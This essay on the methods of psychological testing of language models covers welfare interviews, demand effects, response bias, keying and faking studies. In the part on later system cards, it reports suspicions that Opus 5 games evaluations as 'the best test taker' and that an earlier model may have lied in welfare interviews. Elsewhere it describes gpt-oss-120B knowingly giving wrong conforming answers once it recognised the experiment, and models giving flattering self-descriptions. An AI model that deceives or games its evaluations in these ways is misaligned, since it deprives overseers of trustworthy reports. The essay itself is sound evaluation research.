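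The psychiatrist then wrote a test with 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or projection, and 75 control prompts that gave the model nothing to be defensive about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies using a clinical rubric. Mythos Preview showed a defence in 2 per cent of its responses, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.1 in 11 per cent and Opus 4 in 15 per cent.

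| Control | Therapy sessions | Prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for every model | No, the sessions were open-ended | Yes |
| Comparison with other models | None mentioned | Four earlier Claude models |
| Control questions | None mentioned | 75 |
| Scorer other than the examiner | None mentioned | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Scorer kept unaware of which model answered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
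| Second scorer | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The test is clearly the better-controlled half, but another Claude model scored the replies. If Claude models share a calm, analytical style, a Claude judge may score that style as healthy and miss the defences it conceals. The judge did detect some of this, since the defence it found most often was intellectualisation, which means using excessive thought to avoid a feeling. Comparing its scores with clinicians' scores for a sample of the same replies would show how reliable they are.

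The order of the top models is also less certain than it looks. If the percentages refer to the 400 provoking prompts, Mythos Preview gave about 8 defensive replies and Opus 4.6 about 16. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/400 + 0.04 × 0.96/400) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The 2-point gap between them could therefore well be due to chance, although the 13-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4 is too large for that.

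For the therapy sessions, the simplest improvement would be to have the psychiatrist interview two or three models without knowing which was which, and have a colleague read the transcripts. A more demanding version would copy Rosenthal by telling some clinicians to expect a troubled patient and others a healthy one.

### Later system cards and their critics

The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in much the same way as earlier models, so his criticisms of the framework still apply. Opus 5 remained hard to nudge, and it gave its own situation the highest rating so far. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos*, Mythos 5 was "reasonably robust to framing" but less so than Opus 4.8, so the trend towards models that are harder to sway has not been entirely steady.

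His main objection is that Opus 5 looks to him like "the best test taker", and a good test taker would get the same scores as a model that was doing well. He doesn't rule out that it is doing well. Opus 5 said in 97 per cent of its interviews that its reports were unreliable because it can't look inside itself properly, and in 74 per cent that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

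One result shows how much the material supplied with an interview can change a model's answers. Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41 per cent. After Anthropic gave it internal documents and the draft system card, the estimate fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. The blogger calls this stacking the deck, or else anchoring on an earlier system card. The documents may contain good reasons for a lower estimate, but an examiner who supplies them and reports only the second figure cannot tell whether the model was persuaded by evidence or complied with the company's view.

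Other critics doubt the setting. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 3* suggests that an earlier model may sometimes have lied in welfare interviews, but stresses that nobody knows what was going on. Published model cards can end up in the next model's training text, and Anima argues that the model learns from their clinical style that it is a subject of study and selection, which is likely to spoil later evaluations.

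### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

Expectations can also come from the design of a famous experiment, even if the researcher running it has none. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In the classic experiment, participants write an essay against their own opinion, which often then shifts towards the essay's position. According to the theory, the shift is greater when they believe they chose to write the essay.

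The team asked GPT-4o to write an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about the normal distribution. They then asked the model four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, telling it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In the second, larger study of 900 conversations, half the prompts said the model could "freely choose" which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. The other half told it which essay to write. The averages below are in standard deviations of the combined ratings, and higher numbers mean a better opinion of Putin.

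| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay was 1.76 when the researchers told the model which kind to write and 2.32 when they offered it a choice. So about three quarters of the shift appeared without a choice. The researchers thought this part might come from the context window, because a model that has just produced praise tends to keep praising. They attributed the rest to something like a human sense of self, but said explicitly that the results don't imply consciousness. The effect of choice remained after they adjusted for the essays' quality and positivity, as rated by Claude 3.5.

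The effect sizes reached d = 4.2, which the team calls enormous by human standards. The comparison with human effect sizes is misleading because these figures, like O'Malley's for anxiety, are calculated from the spread between runs of one model.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying a finished one in others. GPT-4o's ratings shifted towards the essay in both cases. Nobody feels dissonance about an essay that somebody else wrote, so the main effect can be explained without assuming the model has a self. The experiment did not vary choice, so it did not test the extra shift seen when the model was given a choice. On that point they argue only that small changes in a prompt often have large and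 strange effects on a model.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr's team say that they never claimed more than mimicry and that new data invalidate the evidence against them. Lehr had already told PsyPost that it was unclear how consistently the effect would replicate or whether other models would show it (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*).

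### Whether the model knew the experiment

Neither side's experiments test the simpler explanation that GPT-4o learned the expected result from its training data. Most psychology textbooks cover dissonance, and the instruction that the writer may choose freely but that one essay would be more useful came from the human experiments. A model trained on hundreds of summaries saying that choice increases the shift could produce a larger shift when the prompt contains the word "choose". This would not depend on what the researchers expected, and they say they had predicted that choice would make no difference.

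Recent work with people makes this explanation more plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a repeat of the experiment with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees became more favourable to them, but those who had a choice shifted no more than those who had none. If GPT-4o were copying how people behave, it should have shown the same pattern, but it shifted more when given a choice, as the textbooks describe. This is suggestive at best, because the topics and instructions differed and GPT-4o could be sensitive to choice for another reason.

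*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour changes when it knows the experiment. It uses Solomon Asch's conformity task, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing a unanimous group give a wrong answer. When the experiment was not named, none of the models conformed at a rate distinguishable from zero. Naming it had no effect on two Llama models but sharply increased conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In its conforming replies, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. The effect was 89 per cent as large on an altered version of the task (85.8 per cent against 96.7), so the model was not simply reciting one famous study.

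An examiner can check for this before running a classic experiment. She describes the procedure to a fresh copy of the model and asks it to predict the result, as Orne suggested doing with people. She can also run the experiment with a false label, such as a note saying that research has found that choice reduces the shift. If the effect reverses, the model is following the expected result.

### Users' opinions and personal details

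Users who volunteer an opinion also give the model an expectation. How much this matters seems to depend on whether the question has a right answer. The unlabelled models ignored the group when judging line lengths, which have a right answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instead had models fill in a blank in a sentence, where several words may fit. The researchers first asked each model 100 times to learn which words it preferred. They then offered it pairs of words, with invented participants all choosing the one that the model had picked less often alone. All six frontier models conformed. Personality items are more like the blanks than the lines, because nothing outside the model makes a rating of 3 wrong.

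Personal details about the user also affect a model's answers, in ways that depend on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same questions with and without a short description of the user, including age, education and Big Five traits. The description generally made the models more validating and more hesitant. It also made them challenge the user's view of the problem more often when giving advice, but give up their own position more easily in debates. In a ten-round test, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. Neither the extra length nor the demographic details alone explained these effects.

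In most of these comparisons, the judge saw two answers and picked the more validating or more open one, so the results show how often the description shifted an answer but not by how much. Even so, an examiner should leave out who she is, what she studies and why she is interested, unless she is studying the effect of such details.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a single rate of giving in doesn't show how a model's response changes with the strength of the pressure. In an invented example, one model moves its moral judgement by 1 point whether the user hints or insists, while another doesn't move when the user hints but moves by 2 points when the user insists. Both move by 1 point on average. The difference matters for psychological testing because most examiners hint and few insist. Using several strengths of hint is therefore better than using one.

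### Scripts and scorers

A script prevents the examiner from following up selectively. It should fix the order of the questions, the permitted follow-ups and when to use each one, for example "Can you say more about that?" after any answer under 50 words. If a model conducts the interview, the examiner should publish its instructions as part of the script. An interviewing model from the same company as the model being tested may share that model's tendencies, much as Rosenthal's assistants picked up the bias of the person who had trained them. Repeating some interviews with another company's model as the interviewer would show whether this affects the results.

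Each conversation should contain only one wording. If the leading and counter-leading versions appear in the same conversation, the model will easily detect what the examiner is comparing. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a law article that uses models to study what people consider reasonable, treats each session as a separate subject and randomly assigns sessions to conditions. This is easy to do with a model and gives the examiner the same protection as a randomised trial.

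Scripts don't help with ambiguous answers. In the Putin study, GPT-4o gave both a number and a verbal description, which sometimes disagreed. It might call Putin a "Slightly to Somewhat Bad" leader, which corresponds to 2.5, but rate him 3.5. Three members of the team coded the transcripts, and the main analysis averaged the two kinds of answer. For the essays against Putin, the effect of choice was significant with the verbal descriptions (P = 0.015) but not with the numbers (P = 0.069). Lehr and colleagues have a statistical explanation for the weaker result, and the effect was stronger for the essays in his favor. Even so, when a result depends on which form of the answer people code, the coders shouldn't be able to see the condition, and a full transcript shows them which essay the model wrote.

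To blind the scoring, the examiner keeps only each question and its answer, replaces the model's name with a code, and shuffles the answers from all conditions together. At least two scorers then rate the answers separately. Afterwards, the examiner asks the scorers to guess the condition of each answer. If there are two conditions and they guess right 80 per cent of the time, the answers revealed the condition and the blinding failed, which the examiner should report.

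A judge model needs the same treatment, and it also allows a test that wouldn't work on human scorers, who would probably remember an answer they had already read. The examiner gives the judge each answer twice in separate conversations, labelled once as coming from a troubled model and once as coming from a calm one. If the average score is 4 with one label and 6 with the other, the judge has an expectancy effect of 2 points.

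### Simulated participants who guess the hypothesis

An examiner can look for hidden cues in a script before using it by trying it on simulated participants like those of Hazra and colleagues. One of these, a 63-year-old craftsman who makes tatami mats, compared a new question with his earlier answers before replying, so he was responding to the survey as a whole.

The same set-up could be used to find out what a script reveals about the researchers' aims. The examiner runs the draft with 50 simulated participants, then asks each one what the study is about and which result the researchers want. Suppose 35 say the researchers expect more worry, 5 say less and 10 have no idea. Most participants have then picked up an expectation of more worry from the script, and the examiner can look through their reasoning for the sentence that suggested it, rewrite that sentence and repeat the test.

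She should use the model she intends to test, because a different one may guess better or worse. Hazra and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always explain the answer that follows, so a guess missing from the reasoning may still have affected the rating. And a participant who guesses the hypothesis may not act on it, as Mummolo and Peterson found with people. The exercise can therefore locate cues but can't measure their effect on the score.

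### Bounding the effect with opposite hints

An examiner can't remove every cue, but she can measure how much adding a strong one changes the score. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth tell some participants that the researchers expect a higher response than usual, and others that the researchers expect a lower one. If the hidden cues in the ordinary study are weaker than these deliberate hints, the answer without any cues must lie between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks with people, mild hints moved behaviour by only a small amount, 0.13 standard deviations on average. We shouldn't assume that models will be as steady, because two framings of the same question produced results 24 points apart for Mythos Preview.

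For a personality inventory, the "high" hint might be "We expect models like you to report more worry than average on these questions", and the "low" hint would replace "more" with "less". The control condition gets a sentence of similar length that states no expectation, such as "We are collecting answers to these questions from several models." Without that sentence, the hints would differ from the control both in announcing a study and in stating an expected direction.

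The scores below are invented averages on a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, with 100 sessions in each cell.

| Model | "Low" hint | No hint | "High" hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Without a hint, A scores 1.0 above B. The least favourable case for A is that hidden cues had raised its score and lowered B's, so the examiner compares A's lowest average with B's highest:

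2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2

A is still ahead. The most favourable case is 3.3 − 1.7 = 1.6, so the true difference lies between 0.2 and 1.6. The averages also contain sampling error. If the standard deviation between sessions is 0.5, each average has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.07. The 95 per cent margin is therefore about 0.14. Subtracting this from the smallest difference, 0.2, leaves 0.06, so A remains narrowly ahead.

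A also scores 0.6 above C without a hint, but in the least favourable case the difference is 2.6 − 2.9 = −0.3, so the ranking could reverse. A does score higher than C in every column, by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If the examiner believes that both models pick up the same expectation from the same questionnaire, she can report that A scores higher under identical hints. If they might pick up different expectations, she should use the stricter comparison and say that she can't rank them.

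Anthropic's figures for the welfare choices allow a partial version of the same calculation. Mythos Preview's lowest share is 59 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's highest is 57, so their ranges are 2 points apart. Opus 4.6 ranges from 47 to 90 per cent, which overlaps with almost the whole range for Mythos Preview. None of these framings pushed the models the other way, so the real ranges are probably wider, and even those of Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview might overlap.

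The method assumes that a model moves in the direction of the hint, which doesn't always happen. If the "high" hint gives 2.8 and no hint gives 3.0, the model is overcorrecting, and the scores from the two hints no longer enclose the unhinted score. The examiner should then try milder hints and publish the reversal if it persists. Scores at the end of the scale are also a problem. The chatbots that scored almost zero on the GAD-7 after a neutral interview could hardly have scored lower, so a "low" hint would barely have moved them, and that half of the bound would have looked tight even if the models were susceptible to hints.

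## Separating answering habits from traits

A model can agree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and it may do so without any hint from the examiner, because it tends to choose high numbers or the word "agree". On a questionnaire with only statements like the first, this habit looks like anxiety. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that such habits explain most of the differences between models that human questionnaires seem to reveal.

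### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

They describe each answer x as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

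Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the average rating on the forward items and R the average on the reverse items, before the scorer flips them, then

F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2
b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model rates neuroticism items from 1 to 5 and averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = +0.9, a strong tendency to choose high numbers.

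A questionnaire with only forward items would have given a score of 4.2, and one with only reverse items would have given 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. By the human norms used earlier for GPT-4 (mean 3.04, standard deviation 0.88), those scores fall at the 91st and 23rd percentiles, and the trait estimate of 3.3 falls at the 62nd. The all-forward version could also rank models in the wrong order. A second model with a trait level of 3.6 and no bias would score 3.6 on it and look much calmer than the first, although its trait level is higher.

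The equation does not account for a preference for the middle or the ends of the scale, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait of 3 and a bias of 0, so it looks like an ordinary respondent with no bias.

### Differences between 56 models

The same equation gives a test for a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average will have a low reverse average, and the correlation ρ between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise and fall together. With enough items to make the noise negligible,

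ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

and rearranging this gives the share of the differences that comes from bias:

share = (1 + ρ)/2

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five inventory in which 40 to 60 per cent of each trait's items were reverse-keyed. They had answers from 20,993 people and 56 models, made up of 46 open models that anyone can download and 10 proprietary ones. Each model saw each item in a new conversation at temperature 0, with instructions to act as a respondent and give only a valid answer.

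| Trait | ρ for models | ρ for people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84 per cent of the differences between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9 per cent of the differences between people. Across the five traits, it accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Five of the models gave every item the same number, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them.

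These percentages describe differences between models, so they depend on which models are in the group. Half of the open models had about 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, which is small by current standards. The ten proprietary models also showed positive but weaker correlations. On an index of bias averaged over several instruments, the open models scored 0.48, the proprietary ones 0.23 and the average person 0.09.

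Comparing models with the average of many people's answers makes the models look more biased, because individual habits of agreeing and disagreeing cancel out in the average. Compared with a typical individual, the proprietary models were about as biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, size made little difference. The headline figure probably overstates the problem for someone testing a leading chatbot, but such a model can still be more biased than a typical person.

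### How a reliability coefficient can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its items go together. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs, after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Answers to different items can correlate because the items measure the same trait or because the same answering habit affects them all. In an invented example with a ten-item questionnaire, noise adds 0.4 to the variance of every answer in each group.

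| Respondents differ mainly in | Trait variance | Bias variance | α, all items forward | α, half the items reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

When agreeing with any item raises the score, the questionnaire gives the same excellent figure for both groups. Reversing half the items reveals the second group's habit of agreeing, because agreement then raises some scores and lowers others.

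Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 real instruments, made up of the five personality scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks. The share of reversed items ranged from none to half. As it rose, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell almost in a straight line (r = −0.95). Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items and around zero or below on balanced ones. People's answers also became less consistent, but the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41).

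The pattern held when the researchers let the conversation build up, reversed the answer scale or read the models' probabilities directly. It also held for smaller and larger open models. Negation doesn't seem to explain it, since leaving out reverse-keyed items containing "not" barely changed the personality results.

A low alpha can mean that the respondents have no consistent trait or that they all have the trait to the same degree, since alpha depends on differences between respondents. If post-training made every chatbot equally calm, a good neuroticism scale would have a low alpha across chatbots.

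Alpha can also look normal when models answer unlike people. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated people's answers to questions about computers and mobile devices had an alpha near 0.94, within 0.02 of the human figure. Their answers to each item had about half the variance of real people's, but the variance of their total scores was smaller in the same proportion, so alpha was almost the same. Among real people who had not been online in the past month, 78 per cent of answers about computers were in the lowest category, compared with 17 per cent among simulated people with the same background.

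Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found a similar narrowing when 37 models simulated Lithuanian employees. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The researchers warn that such overly consistent answers inflate reliability figures.

Consistency over repeated runs can mislead too. Fedorinina and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of a score by its average. A standard deviation of 1 point is therefore a variation of 50 per cent for an average depression score of 2, but only 1.25 per cent for an average openness score of 80. Some of the largest variations occurred on scales with very low averages, so dividing by the average may partly explain their finding that symptoms are less stable than personality. A model that gave every item the same number on every run would have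 zero variation and count as perfectly stable.

### Choosing between gambles

Answering habits can distort a model's choices as well as its self-descriptions. Suppose every problem in a task offers a certain 50 euros as option A and a gamble as option B. A model that tends to pick B will look fond of risk. If half the problems put the gamble under A, the habit's effect cancels out, just as it does with reverse-keyed items.

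Meyer and colleagues included three such tasks among their 29 instruments and found that they did no better than questionnaires. On one of them, alpha was −0.52. The bias was larger on the risk instruments overall (0.51) than on the personality instruments (0.30). The researchers suggest that training text contains more about how people answer personality tests than about how they answer risk questionnaires.

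One task is weaker evidence than the others because the position of the risky option was correlated with whether the gamble was about winning or losing money. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a model that did the same would appear to have a position bias.

### Saying yes and saying no

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the same habit in five models, mostly with questions about legal texts. Braun asked neutral questions, such as whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and then rephrased them as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

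Braun's published counts suggest something else. A respondent with no answering habit says "yes" to one of the "agree" and "disagree" versions and "no" to the other, so "yes" should make up half of the combined answers. In English it makes up 60 to 65 per cent for four of the models and 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Braun got a different result because he compared the "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. But answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid.

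The excess of "yes" answers could still come from misreading "disagree" rather than from a bias toward "yes". *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that all the models it examined struggled to stay consistent when a negation reversed the meaning of a question. It also noted that a model that always answers positively scores high on consistency when the order of the options changes.

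Models seem to differ in which answer they favor. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no", so an examiner can't apply the same correction to every model.

### Flattering answers count as trait

Meyer and colleagues argue that the bias they found is not a form of sycophancy. Sycophancy would probably make models agree too much, so the biases should all be positive, but some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Flattering answers would not show up as bias anyway. A model giving answers that make it look calm would disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". Because those answers move in opposite directions, the equation attributes them to the trait.

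The argument is convincing about the bias, but it doesn't rule out that sycophancy affects test scores. Each model answered isolated items, with no user whose opinion it could adopt. In a longer conversation, an examiner's hopes could still change the answers, and the change would count as trait in the equation if it followed the meaning of the items.

In the Luxembourg therapy study, ChatGPT scored the maximum of 80 on the Penn State Worry Questionnaire when given one item at a time and the minimum of 16 when given the whole questionnaire at once. To score 80, it must have averaged 5 on the forward items and 1 on the reverse items. To score 16, it must have averaged 1 and 5. The trait estimate is therefore 3 + (5 − 1)/2 = 5 for the first score and 3 + (1 − 5)/2 = 1 for the second. The bias estimate is zero both times, so the test gave opposite results with no detectable response bias.

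Balanced keying therefore removes the part of the score that comes from answering regardless of what the items mean, but it does not remove socially desirable responding. What remains can reflect a disposition, a flattering self-description or a role. This fits the 2024 Big Five experiment, where reversing every item only halved GPT-4's shift towards desirable answers. Reducing socially desirable responding takes other methods, such as making the model choose between equally flattering statements.

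### Recognisable models with changeable answers

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) seems at first to contradict Meyer and colleagues. The researchers gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, then trained classifiers to identify which model had produced a set of answers. When trained on four of the runs and tested on the fifth, the best classifier was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Classifiers trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones were right up to 78 per cent of the time.

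The models could also answer "N/A" if an item had no meaning for an AI, and about 13 per cent of items had no valid rating after up to five attempts. The rate was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model 67 to 78 per cent of the time.

These results show that each model answers in its own stable way, but an answering habit can make a model as recognisable as a trait can. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias is stable, especially within the same type of instrument. Shao and colleagues did not compare forward and reverse items, so they can't tell how much of each profile comes from habit.

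The largest differences between models show why answering habits are hard to separate from traits. Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance and opposition to equality, while most of the other models scored low. The questionnaire for these attitudes has equal numbers of forward and reverse items, so a model that chose high numbers regardless of the statements would score in the middle of the scale. It would therefore look more dominant than models that consistently rejected dominance and inequality. The raw answers are public, so anyone could check whether Kimi-K2's scores reflect a trait or an answering habit.

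Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their designs. Meyer and colleagues made the models answer every item, including ones such as "I like to go to parties". If a model has nothing to report, its answer will mostly reflect its answering habits. Shao and colleagues let models decline to answer. Most of their models were also proprietary, and proprietary models were less biased in Meyer and colleagues' study.

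Tosato and colleagues changed the order and wording of the items, whereas Shao and colleagues kept them the same. Larger models' answers to the same question varied less from run to run, but they still varied. Part of the improvement may be a ceiling effect, since larger models also gave more extreme ratings, and a model that always answers 5 cannot go any higher. In the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the items added to the variation caused by reordering them. Reasoning before answering usually made the models give each answer a higher probability, but it also made their answers less consistent between runs.

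The figure of more than 0.3 points describes single items. If the items vary independently, the average of an eight-item scale varies by about 0.3/√8 = 0.11 points, which is much less alarming. But averaging doesn't reduce the variation if all the items shift together. An examiner can find out which is happening by calculating the spread of the scale scores.

A model can be recognisable under fixed conditions and still change its answers when the conditions change. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, give the best evidence that models differ in more than their answering habits. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words for qualities such as morality, concreteness or how exciting they are, collecting about 75 million ratings. They then divided the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general bias, each model's own reaction to particular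 words, and noise. Models' reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34 per cent for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also helped to predict its unusual ratings on the others.

Wulff co-wrote both this study and the one with 56 models, so the two are meant to be consistent. Models differ in ways that general response bias can't explain, but a distinctive way of rating words is not the same as neuroticism. Kriegmair and Wulff also don't know whether these differences would hold in other contexts or predict behaviour.

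| Study | What changed | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Direction of the items, across 56 models | Whether models differ in their response to content or in their habits |
| Shao and colleagues | Repeated runs, language and, in a side test, the instructions | Whether a model's answers are recognisable |
| Tosato and colleagues | Order and wording of the items | How much the answers depend on presentation |
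| Kriegmair and Wulff | The word that each model rates | Whether models differ beyond general bias and noise |

### Balancing a test and checking the result

An examiner should choose an inventory with roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait, and publish the average for each kind separately so that readers can calculate each model's bias. Short scales make the estimates imprecise. If answers to different items have a standard deviation of 1 point, five forward and five reverse items give the trait and bias estimates a standard error of 0.32 each. With 24 of each, the fewest that Meyer and colleagues had for any personality trait, the standard error is 0.14. If the examiner has to write new reverse items, "I keep my cool" is better than "I do not worry about things", because models handle negation badly.

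Flipping the answer scale is a separate check. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) kept the numbers and reversed the labels, so that 1 took 5's original label. In the example with a trait of 3.3 and a bias of +0.9, the result depends on what the model's habit is attached to. The ratings below are converted back to the original direction.

| Answer scale | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
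|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Flipped, if the model prefers high numbers | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| Flipped, if the model prefers to agree | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.9 |

Averaging runs with the usual and flipped scales removes a preference for high numbers but not a preference for agreeing. Flipping is therefore most useful for questionnaires such as the GAD-7, which has no reverse-keyed items. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) flipped the scale in half of its runs and found an average difference of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Its model had only 3.5 billion parameters, and a larger one may shift less.

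Reversing the labels for every item in a run doesn't balance the items, because the answering habit still shifts every score in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the labels for only half the items in a questionnaire. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, but it would take much less work than writing new reverse-keyed items.

The examiner should run these checks in the same format as the real test. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), option order had little effect on most models, but GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Researchers disagree about whether models favour a position or a label such as "A". *GYROval* (2026) concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's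 interface.

The examiner should also use several wordings of the instructions and the items. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent prompts gave one model significantly different personality scores. If earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, the examiner should shuffle the items. In *CAPE* (2025), item order changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama model, especially when items for the same trait were grouped together, but it hardly affected two GPT models.

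Giving a 60-item inventory one item per request, with 20 wordings and both answer scales, takes 60 × 20 × 2 = 2,400 requests. The examiner calculates the trait and the bias for every wording and scale. If the trait estimate stays between 3.2 and 3.4, she can report it alongside the bias. If it ranges from 2.5 to 4, the model has no single score on that inventory, and she should report the range instead of the average.

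## Measuring and reducing flattering self-descriptions

Balanced keying does not detect flattering answers, so the examiner also needs to know how far flattery could move the score and to use a format that leaves less room for it. Psychologists who test job applicants have worked on both problems for decades, since applicants have a reason to seem hard-working and calm.

### Telling the test-taker to make a good impression

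In an instructed-faking study, researchers give people an inventory with instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. The difference in scores shows how easily people can fake it. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, pooled human studies that compared a rating-scale test with a matching forced-choice one. Faking raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations with ratings and by 0.41 with forced choice.

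In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used the same method on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented personas with preset Big Five profiles. The researchers told the personas either to answer honestly or to "give a really good impression", in wording from a 1997 study of people, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

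For every persona, the team estimated the trait level θ under both instructions and took the difference:

Δ = θ(good impression) − θ(honest)

d_z = (average of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ)

The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive d_z always means a more flattering profile. Suppose five personas' neuroticism scores change by −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3 (invented numbers). The changes have an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so with the sign reversed, d_z is 0.6/0.22 = 2.7.

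This d_z is much larger than the human 0.75, but the two figures may not be on the same scale. An ordinary effect size, d, divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the scores, while d_z divides it by the standard deviation of the changes. If the personas' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same shift is an ordinary d of 0.6. The d_z is large because the five personas all moved by similar amounts. Okada and colleagues describe the models' shifts with ratings as comparable to people's, but they also warn that the human figures come from many different tests and scoring methods. An examiner who reports d_z should also report the average shift.

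### Building pairs of equally flattering statements

When a test-taker must choose between two statements that sound equally good, neither choice is more flattering. Building such a test requires a desirability rating for every statement. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 statements from a public Big Five inventory, from 1 (very undesirable for an adult) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the results.

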